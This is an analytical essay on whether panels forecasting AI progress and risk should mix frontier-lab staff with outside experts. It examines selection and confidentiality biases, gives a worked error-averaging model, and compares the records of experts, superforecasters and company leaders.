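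*Curb your enthusiasm* (2019), a study of earnings and optimism, builds on evidence that self-employment attracts optimists. It found that self-employed optimists earn less than self-employed realists, which suggests that some optimists started businesses because they overestimated their chances. Similarly, people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a stronger reason to join a frontier lab than people who think the technology is overrated.

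Selection can skew a panel even when every member is honest and nobody's job has changed their mind. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers. Half put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and half at 10%, so the average is 5.5%. Labs employ 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. The labs then have 200 people who say 1% and 50 who say 10%, an average of 2.8%, while the researchers outside average 6.4%, so neither average matches that of the whole field.

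Suppose a panel invites all 250 lab staff, of whom 50 put the risk at 10% and 200 put it at 1%. If half of the worried group reply but only a tenth of the others, the panel will hear from 25 people who say 10% and 20 who say 1%, an average of 6%. The insiders would then look more worried than the field as a whole, although four-fifths of lab staff would say 1%. These reply rates are invented, but lab staff did answer LEAP's first survey less often than other people it invited. Weighting their replies can't restore the right mix of opinions.

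If employees who lose faith in a company's safety work resign, the remaining staff will be more confident in it on average, even if none of them has changed their mind. People who left recently may then give a panel views it can no longer get from current employees.

### Limits on speaking

Confidentiality differs from the other three mechanisms because it affects what people say without changing what they believe. Shlegeris writes that the lab researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of. Even a frank private conversation with such a researcher therefore gives an outsider only some of the facts. If researchers can share good news more easily than bad, the outsider will end up too optimistic even if nobody lies.

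Staff can also skew a panel by declining to answer. Suppose ten employees of one lab sit on a panel, and four of them know whether the company will release a certain model by March. The other six are guessing and say 50%. If a release is planned, the four stay silent to protect the secret, and the average is 50%. If no release is planned, the four have no secret to protect and say 5%, so the average falls to 32%. If releases happen half the time, the insiders' forecasts will average 41%, below the true rate of 50%, even though each person behaved reasonably. The organiser could avoid this by asking members to decide before the survey which topics they will skip, whatever the answer is.

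Restrictions also apply to some outsiders. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the labs' safety claims. They write that developers can currently do a lot to shape the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses such information. Readers of public reports often can't tell whether a negative finding was softened or withheld. A panel member who evaluates models under a contract that gives the developer this control may therefore work under limits much like an employee's.

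An organiser may still be able to get a number from a forecaster who isn't free to give her reasons, because a number in an anonymous survey reveals much less than an explanation. But the other panel members can't judge an unexplained number.

### Which way the bias runs in AI

The four mechanisms don't all skew forecasts in the same direction, and their effect depends on the question. A lab benefits when investors, customers and recruits believe its models will soon be very capable, so its staff may overestimate the pace of progress. It also benefits when regulators and customers believe its models are safe, so its staff may underestimate the danger. But the commercial incentive to play down danger is unclear, because a warning that a technology could be catastrophic also implies that it is powerful, and strict rules may burden a company's smaller rivals more than the company itself.

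Safety staff who joined a lab out of worry may lean towards higher risk forecasts. But they may hold the same shares as their colleagues, and some may feel reassured because they can see the safeguards they built. Company leaders have tended to be slightly too optimistic about the pace of AI progress, but that is weak evidence of whether they overestimate or underestimate its dangers.

Opposite biases can cancel out in a single headline figure that looks sensible. Suppose a forecaster accepts the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe by 2050, which are 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. She thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, so her overall estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. A lab employee thinks rapid progress is 80% likely but puts the risk at half the experts' figure in each case, so his estimate is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.1%.

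The forecasters disagree by a factor of two about both the speed of progress and the danger that comes with it, but their totals are close enough that an organiser might conclude they agree. They would give different advice about almost any policy, because one expects powerful models soon and sees less need to restrict them. By asking about speed and danger separately, the organiser could see the disagreement and look for different biases in each answer.

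### A lab that surveys only its own staff

Labs sometimes run small panels made up entirely of insiders. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes the results of a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on the tools and software around it.

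The survey answers helped Anthropic judge whether the model had crossed a threshold in its safety policy for automating AI research. The company decided it had not, mainly because in daily use the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic said it had not discussed the answers with respondents this time, and that doing so would probably have lowered the numbers, as it had with the previous model.

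Using insiders for this question makes sense, because they had worked with the model, they knew what junior researchers at the company do, and nobody outside could have given an informed answer. But all 18 worked for the company whose obligations depended on the result, which could have biased them in either direction. People who are proud of a model may overrate it, while people who don't want the company slowed down may be reluctant to say that the model has crossed a threshold.

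The sample was also very small. If the 18 had been a random sample of a large staff, one "yes" would be consistent with about 0.1% to 27% of the staff agreeing. A larger survey would narrow that range but not remove a bias that the whole staff shared. METR's criticisms of the sample size and wording of an Anthropic staff survey also apply to this one.

Follow-up conversations can make matters worse if the company talks only to people who gave the surprising answer. Some people may have misunderstood the question whether they said "yes" or "no", but if the company rechecks only the "yes" answers, corrections can only lower their number. A fair follow-up would question a random selection of both groups, preferably with someone outside the company asking. An outsider could also have settled before the survey what counts as a "drop-in replacement" and how many "yes" answers would change the company's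 decision.

### What skews the outsiders

Outsiders have biases too, even with no money at stake. Good general forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, then adjust. This works well for elections and coups, but AI has no record of catastrophes, and its progress has sped up. A forecaster who sticks close to past rates will tend to underestimate the pace of progress and the risk of disaster. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* lists anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure, among the errors that affect panel members' initial estimates. The organiser can cause it by quoting a previous panel's median in the question.

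Reputations can skew forecasts too. An academic who has spent ten years arguing that AI is overhyped would find it embarrassing to forecast rapid progress, and a campaigner who warns about extinction would find it just as embarrassing to put the risk at 0.1%. Both stand to lose by changing their minds in public, much as an employee does if her company's shares fall. Anonymous answers should help, though people may have come to believe what they have said so often.

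A person's general outlook can affect their technical judgements. In the Canadian survey, toxicologists looked at the same results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical. Those who saw stronger evidence of cancer in the data also tended to rate nuclear power plants as a high risk to society. That link was modest and held across the whole sample, so working outside industry doesn't make someone's reading of the evidence neutral. The British academics may have been too worried about chemicals, and the industry toxicologists too relaxed.

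Some outsiders have less obvious financial ties. The same FDA records also covered 771 members of the public who spoke at the hearings. At least 37% of these speakers had a financial conflict, compared with 29% of committee members and 27% of voting consultants, although the FDA only encouraged speakers to disclose conflicts and required the others to do so. Patient groups mentioned a financial tie held by the organisation itself in 44 statements, and in 32 of those they acknowledged money from a company that the hearing could affect. An organiser would therefore have been wrong to treat the speakers as a neutral counterweight to the committee.

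Many AI safety nonprofits, academic centres and forecasting projects rely on a small number of philanthropic funders, some of whom made their money in technology or have strong views about AI risk. Taking a grant doesn't determine what a researcher concludes, but funders tend to support people who share their concerns, and researchers who think those concerns are misplaced may not apply. If an evaluator, a policy researcher and a professor on a panel all depend on the same funder, the organiser may have filled three outsider seats with people who were funded partly because they share the same beliefs.

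## Working out when a mixed panel makes smaller errors

Lab staff and outsiders both give biased forecasts, and people on each side tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Whether a panel should mix them depends on how those errors combine when the organiser averages the answers. Adding ten fairly poor forecasters can improve a panel more than adding ten good ones.

### Why more people of the same kind stop helping

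Suppose *n* similar forecasters answer many questions. Each person's error on a question, her forecast minus the true value, is *b* + *u*. The bias *b* is the same for everyone in the group. The remainder *u* differs between people and questions and averages zero. Let σ be the standard deviation of *u*, and ρ the correlation between any two members' remainders.

Averaging the forecasts leaves *b* where it was, because everybody has it. The remainders partly cancel. The variance of their average is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances, each equal to σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the group's average:

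*b*² + (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the remainders are independent (ρ = 0), the second term is σ²/*n*, which shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. If ρ is above zero, the term never falls below ρσ², however many people join.

In this example with invented numbers, a panel forecasts how long a software task the best AI model will be able to complete two years from now. The organiser measures errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an error of +0.3 means a forecast about twice the true value, and −0.5 means a forecast about a third of it. Ten insiders have a bias of +0.3, a spread σ of 0.6 and a correlation ρ of 0.5. Their squared bias is 0.09 and their variance term is 0.036 × 5.5 = 0.198, so their expected squared error is 0.288, which corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of 3.4.

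Inviting ten more insiders cuts the variance term from 0.198 to 0.189, and inviting every employee of every lab would only cut it to 0.18. With ρ at 0.5, ten insiders carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and any larger number would still carry less than two independent ones.

Averaging helps a group much more when its members' forecasts vary widely and their errors are weakly correlated. Weitz (2026) found in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* that company finance chiefs disagree about future economic growth three times as much as professional forecasters do, yet their consensus is as accurate. The finance chiefs' individual errors are large but cancel out, presumably because each of them sees different customers and suppliers, while the professionals study the same statistics.

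So an organiser shouldn't take agreement within a group as a sign of accuracy. The disagreement she can see has an expected variance of σ²(1 − ρ), which is the part of the error that averaging reduces. The shared part, ρσ², shifts every forecast in the same direction, so she can't see it until the outcome is known.

### The rule for two groups

Call the expected squared error of the insiders' average M_I and that of the outsiders' average M_O. If the organiser gives the insiders' average a weight *w* and the outsiders' average the rest, the expected squared error of the mixture is

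*w*²M_I + (1 − *w*)²M_O + 2*w*(1 − *w*)C

C is the expected product of the two groups' errors. It equals the covariance of the two averages plus the product of the two biases. It is therefore high when the groups tend to err in the same direction and negative when they tend to err in opposite directions.

If a panel has only insiders, moving a little weight to outsiders changes the error in proportion to C − M_I, so the error falls only if C is smaller than M_I. If it has only outsiders, moving a little weight to insiders helps only if C is smaller than M_O. Some mixture therefore beats both groups only if C is smaller than both M_I and M_O. C can never be larger than both, so in practice the organiser has to check whether the less accurate group's mistakes overlap too much with those of the more accurate group. When the condition holds, the best weight for the insiders is (M_O − C)/(M_I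 + M_O − 2C).

We now add ten outsiders to the example, with a bias of −0.5, a spread of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3 with one another. Their expected squared error is 0.487, much worse than the insiders' 0.288. The correlation between an insider's remainder and an outsider's is 0.1, so the covariance of the two averages is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048. The product of the biases is −0.15, and their sum, C, is −0.102.

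An equal mix has an error of (0.288 + 0.487 − 0.204)/4 = 0.143, half the insiders' error, and the typical miss falls from a factor of 3.4 to 2.4. The best insider weight, about 0.6, lowers the error only a little further, to 0.133. Slightly more than half the gain comes from the biases offsetting each other, and the rest from averaging the remaining errors, which are only weakly related. Five insiders and five outsiders would have an error of 0.158, while a panel of insiders alone can't get below 0.27, however many it has.

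The result depends on the outsiders being wrong in the opposite direction from the insiders. Suppose instead that the outsiders' bias is +0.5 and that the two groups read the same sources, so the correlation between them is 0.4. The outsiders are just as accurate as before, because squaring removes the sign. But C rises to 0.342, above the insiders' 0.288, and an equal mix scores 0.365, so the organiser would do better with insiders alone.

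Changing one thing at a time separates the two effects:

| Outsiders' bias | Correlation across groups | C | Error of equal mix | Best insider weight | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.102 | 0.143 | 0.60 | 0.133 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.215 | 0.64 | 0.200 |
| +0.5 | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.293 | 0.76 | 0.267 |
| +0.5 | 0.4 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 1 (no outsiders) | 0.288 |

With these numbers, the direction of the outsiders' bias matters more than the correlation. If both groups are biased in the same direction but their errors are otherwise nearly independent, the best weight for the outsiders is still about a quarter, though giving them half makes the panel very slightly worse than insiders alone.

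A real organiser knows none of these quantities in advance. She can still learn something from the gap between the two groups' averages. Let D be the mean squared gap over many questions, which works out as M_I + M_O − 2C. The error of an equal mix can then be written as

(M_I + M_O)/2 − D/4

D can't be negative, so an equal mix is never worse than the average of the two groups' errors. Mixing therefore limits the error for someone who doesn't know which group to trust. Even in the worst row of the table, the equal mix's error is only 0.077 higher than the insiders' error, and it is 0.122 lower than the outsiders'.

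The organiser can also measure D before anyone knows the truth. The two groups' averages typically differ by a factor of almost ten in the first row and a factor of two in the last. If the two groups on a real panel keep giving similar answers, mixing them can't help or hurt much, and they probably don't have opposite biases that would cancel.

### How far apart the groups are on AI

Murphy and colleagues looked for such gaps in LEAP by comparing its four kinds of expert (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers) on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower AI progress. Testing each pair of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and since the same people answered about several dates and percentiles, the comparisons aren't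 independent and 32 isn't clearly more than chance. The researchers concluded that the groups didn't differ systematically, contrary to the popular belief that economists are the sceptics and AI company employees the enthusiasts.

Small groups make real differences hard to detect, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. Across the same 68 forecasts, a randomly chosen expert was 16 percentage points more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. A difference that size between two groups of about 70 people would be statistically significant less than half the time. Most of the industry group also work outside the leading labs, so the results could show little sign of a distinct insider view even if one exists.

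*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, reports a similar result. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took an average of eight hours to complete, much longer than most surveys. Differences between the groups were small compared with the differences within them. The average probability of slow AI progress by 2030 was 39% among economists, 45% among superforecasters and 41% among the public, while the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from about 17% to 60%.

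This is better evidence about AI experts in general than about insiders. The researchers combined industry and policy staff into one group for most of their analysis, and the industry staff came from companies that apply frontier models as well as companies that build them.

The groups disagreed more when asked about a more distant and stranger future. All of them expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year in the late 2020s. For the late 2040s, supposing that AI had made rapid progress by 2030, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. The gap between the economists and the AI experts is 1.8 points, so D/4 in the equal-mix formula is 0.81. If growth turned out to be 4.5%, the average of their two medians, 4.4%, would be almost exactly right. If it turned out to be 7%, the average would be much better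 than the economists' forecast and much worse than the AI experts'.

Published forecasts are much further apart than survey answers. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham in which almost all the economists expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3% a year, while people he calls AI insiders expect much more, up to perhaps 30%. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, before participants had heard one another's arguments, the median superforecaster gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%.

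These findings don't necessarily conflict with the surveys. People who write long public forecasts tend to have strong views, while surveys also reach their quieter colleagues. The questions also differ. AI risk panels mostly forecast the distant, extreme outcomes on which the groups have differed most, so LEAP's small gaps on ride-hailing or work hours may not carry over to questions about catastrophe.

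Lab leaders' forecasts are further from the panels' than their staff's seem to be. Murphy and colleagues quote company leaders who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while LEAP's average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the survey's rapid-progress scenario. This fits Todd's finding that leaders slightly overestimated progress while almost everyone else underestimated it. These opposite biases meet the condition in the first row of the table. So for forecasts of the pace of AI, adding a few company leaders to a panel of academics might reduce the panel's error more than adding many of their engineers. However, leaders' public statements may not match what they would say in an anonymous survey.

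Superforecasters differ from LEAP's experts more than the four kinds of expert differ from one another. They predicted less progress than the experts on 26% of the 68 forecasts and more on 4%. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected more progress in drug discovery, with AI-discovered drugs making up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

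The gap has been closing, though. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its members how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap roughly halved in nine months. Both groups had watched the same models come out and read the same benchmark results. That may have made both more accurate, but it also weakens the case for having both on a panel, because they are now more likely to misread the news in the same way.

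### What disagreement among experts can't reveal

Experts can disagree widely, and not by profession, without their errors being close to independent, so a large panel may not average those errors away. LEAP's data do seem to support near-independence, though. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three figures, averaged the distributions, and split the variance of the result into two parts. Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts made up 49% of it, and disagreement between experts made up 51%.

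Those shares are implausible if taken at face value. If an expert is unbiased and states her uncertainty correctly, her stated variance should match her expected squared error, σ². Disagreement between experts has an expected variance of σ²(1 − ρ). If the two are equal, ρ is about zero, and the average of more than 300 experts would be almost exactly right about work hours or drug sales in 2030 and 2040. More likely, the experts' ranges are too narrow and they share errors that don't show up in the split. Murphy and colleagues note that the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgements.

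An organiser can accidentally introduce an error that the whole panel shares. LEAP gives its members background figures with each question, and it told them that generative AI assisted about 2% of American work hours. That number came from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Insiders and outsiders started from the same low figure, so even a balanced panel couldn't have averaged the error out. We can't tell from the answers how far it lowered their median forecast of 18% for 2030.

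### Employees betting on their own company

Prediction markets inside companies are the best test of how employees' errors correlate, because the companies know how each question turned out. Google ran the largest, starting in April 2005. Employees used an artificial currency to bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use Gmail, and each quarter Google turned their winnings into raffle tickets for $10,000 of prizes. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) studied the trades of 1,463 employees up to September 2007 in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*.

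The traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. In markets with only two answers, the answer that was better for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true only about 20% of the time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

The optimism appeared only on questions about things employees controlled, such as finishing projects and opening offices, and not in forecasts of demand or of outside events that mattered to Google. This is awkward for an AI panel because a lab's staff have more private information about its next model than about any other subject, but may also be too optimistic about its schedule.

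The staff's errors also moved together. The day after Google's share price rose by 2%, the traders overpriced good news by about 4 more points, and the effect disappeared a day later. A rising share price could influence every employee of a listed AI company on the same day. If a panel's ten lab employees all answer on the morning after a successful product launch, their ρ will probably be higher than if they spread their answers over three weeks.

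Employees who sat near each other made similar bets. Cowgill and colleagues knew where each desk was, and found that having a colleague ten feet away who was betting on an outcome made a trader 12 to 20% more likely to bet on it. Bets were most similar among people who shared an office, and less similar among people further apart on the same floor. People on different floors of the same building bet no more alike than people in different cities.

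Google moved its American staff about every 90 days, which let the researchers check whether like-minded people had chosen to sit together. Employees' bets resembled those of their current neighbours and their neighbours from three months earlier, but hardly resembled those of the people they would sit beside three months later. So the agreement came from sitting together. Professional ties mattered less, although the researchers caution that many of the questions had little to do with people's main jobs. Professional ties could matter more than sitting together for AI researchers, who discuss the future of AI as part of their work.

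Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, extended the study to Ford and to Koch Industries, a materials and energy company. They also looked more closely at which Google employees were optimistic. When a market was about a team's project, the team's members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They leaned optimistic and did not profit systematically from their inside view. Experienced engineers at headquarters, who knew a lot about Google's work but weren't on the project, were less optimistic and made money by betting against them.

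That result complicates the idea of an insider, because the most useful traders at Google knew the subject well but had no personal stake in the answer. On an AI panel, similar people might be independent evaluators or lab staff forecasting another team's project.

The three companies' markets still predicted well. Ford's market on weekly car sales had a 25% lower squared error than the company's expert forecaster, although the comparison covered only six models over 13 weeks and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Google's and Koch's markets beat the forecasts implied by the ranges their experts had chosen when they wrote the questions. Koch's 57 traders, who mostly predicted commodity prices and economic statistics, showed almost no bias. This is more evidence that employees are optimistic when they forecast their own work, not in general.

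Ford's employees did badly on a question similar to one an AI panel would face. They had to predict which new car features focus groups would like. In the 15 days of trading that researchers could study, the employees greatly overrated features that had only lukewarm support among the staff, and the focus groups rejected nearly all of them. People who build a product may be good at predicting when it will be ready but poor at predicting how others will receive it.

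At Google, the bias had disappeared by the end of the period. Experienced traders bet against it, and people who kept losing tended to stop trading. An ordinary panel average doesn't correct bias this way, because an optimistic team member's forecast counts as much as anyone else's and nobody can profit by betting against it. Scoring members could correct some of the bias, but Google settled its questions every quarter, and the answer to a question about catastrophe by 2050 would come too late to improve the panel's forecasts.

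### Whether lab staff and safety researchers are separate groups

Many of the outsiders best informed about frontier AI work on AI safety, which makes them natural candidates for a panel. But some of them get their information from friends at the labs, as Shlegeris does. When he asked lab employees how much foresight their jobs gave them, their median answer was close to his own estimate. The estimate could be a good one, or people who talk to one another all the time could have settled on the same number.

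People also move between the groups. LEAP had to allow for members it found through their academic papers who turned out to be working at a leading lab. It sent 172 further invitations based on nominations, and even people who nominated colleagues they expected to disagree with presumably already knew of those colleagues.

Funding also links the groups. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped pay for LEAP and paid for the Chicago Fed survey. That doesn't show that it influenced anyone's forecast, but a shared funder is one more reason to doubt that the outsiders' errors are independent.

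Suppose the organiser from the earlier example fills the ten outsider seats with safety researchers who are exactly as good as the insiders, with a bias of +0.3, a spread of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. If their correlation with the insiders is also 0.5, the effect is the same as doubling the number of insiders, and the formula gives a fall in error from 0.288 to 0.279. If it is 0.4, the error falls to 0.261. The outsiders in the earlier example, who were less accurate but had the opposite bias, reduced it to 0.143.

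Strangers are riskier to add, because they can make the panel worse if they share the insiders' bias, as in the last row of the table. Safety researchers may also agree with lab staff more on some questions than on others. They could agree about how fast models are improving, having heard the same rumours, but disagree about how dangerous the models are. LEAP and the Chicago Fed survey can't settle this, because neither reports safety researchers as a separate group.

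An organiser can find part of the answer by asking panel members whom they turn to for ideas and advice, and who pays for their work. Google asked its employees a similar question about their colleagues in 2006, and researchers used the answers to see which employees bet alike. If half the outsiders on a panel name the same three lab employees, those outsiders are not really outsiders on the questions the three employees talk about.

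## Checking whose forecasts of AI came true

To mix forecasters sensibly, an organiser needs some idea of how accurate each group is and which way it errs. Enough forecasts about AI have now come due to give rough answers for superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders.

### Forecasts made in 2022

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 38 questions scored so far, out of 172, cover subjects including AI, renewable energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

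| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same surprise, which was that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If we count that surprise only once, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

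Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better AI scores may come as much from specialists' usual optimism as from knowledge of AI.

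Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times the gap between the groups. In this tournament, combining forecasts therefore improved accuracy much more than picking the right group would have. But even the combined forecasts were no more accurate than a formula that simply extended the current trend. The questions favoured the formula, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

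The organisers also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on these questions and compared each group's estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. This may be partly because 38 questions, most of them not about AI, can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well. More of the questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

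Other contests from those years showed the same pattern on benchmarks. In one that machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters working through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters still guessed too low.

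But forecasters have not always underestimated AI. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their overall pace "just right". A group whose forecasts look too slow in the 2020s could look sensible again if progress slowed.

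### LEAP's forecasts against events

LEAP's members had seen the surprises of the previous three years before they started forecasting, and still expected too little.

| Question | When asked | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 2025 | 20% chance by 2030 | AI solution published in September 2026, not yet formally validated |
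| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task done with 80% reliability | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The best score on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems, was 29% in August 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts but only 6% of the public gave a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030. The public's median forecast was 50%. Those minorities were right about the level, but like everyone else, they expected progress to be slower than it was.

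Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, when OpenAI published an AI solution to another in September 2026. It addressed the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and Todd says formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, the median expert's 20% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.64, though a quarter of the experts had given at least 50%. LEAP's members were still far closer than the wider profession. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

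LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected no model to reach 33% until 2030, but GPT-5.2 got there almost at once. The miss is smaller than it looks because, as one reader of the institute's post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three.

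Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's account they had reached $100 billion by July.

But superforecasters no longer always expect the slowest progress. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected models to manage 3.5-hour tasks by the end of the year, about the same as the experts, while the median member of the public expected 3 hours. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress on longer tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they thought a model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037. They also put AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050. The eight-hour and AGI forecasts can't be checked yet. Todd predicted six hours by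 the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, models will then need to manage tasks only a third longer to reach eight hours, and even the 2028 forecast may prove too late.

Superforecasters are the insiders on the question of how soon AI will forecast as well as people do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that they were among those who warned most explicitly that AI could win early on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, without really forecasting better. One reason they gave is that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on the test. Superforecasters have a professional interest in that result, so their warning may be partly defensive,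 but it is specific enough for others to check.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd, who judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most and that company leaders slightly overestimated it, isn't neutral. He argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he has sat on LEAP since August 2025. But he also criticizes his own forecasts. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, more than most LEAP members expected, and the best model reached 40% a year earlier. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem or something similar by the end of 2027.

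He blames two mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if every extra point represented the same amount of progress. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a two-point gain on a low score is a reason to expect much larger gains soon.

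Todd's ranking rests on a few independent tests at most, because most of the forecasts he scores concern benchmarks or revenue during the same 18 months of rapid progress. In such a period, the group that expects the most progress will score best, whether or not it has better reasons. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected little visible effect on economic growth and employment by now. The superforecasters would probably have scored better if he had included more questions of that sort.

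One of the most accurate forecasts he found was *AI 2027*, a scenario that described an unusually fast takeoff. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as it described. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. The scenario came from outside the labs, though its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI until 2024, and a simple insider-outsider label doesn't fit such recent leavers well.

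### Company leaders' record

How well the leaders did depends on which leaders and which statements are counted. Several of the best-known predictions failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* estimates that the true share was about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. One LEAP expert called the forecast a "fantastic dud". A commenter on the LessWrong post *2025 in AI predictions* thought Amodei was probably wrong but wouldn't have been surprised by a high true figure. People can still argue about the forecast because nobody specified in advance whose code would count.

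Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That didn't happen either. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists both predictions as misses, along with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad came true. The remaining miss was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

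The site's tally and Todd's favourable verdict conflict less than they seem to. The site tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd measures how late it was. Three misses from three company leaders is also a very small sample. Someone right 70% of the time would miss three in a row about 3% of the time, and someone right half the time would do so 12.5% of the time.

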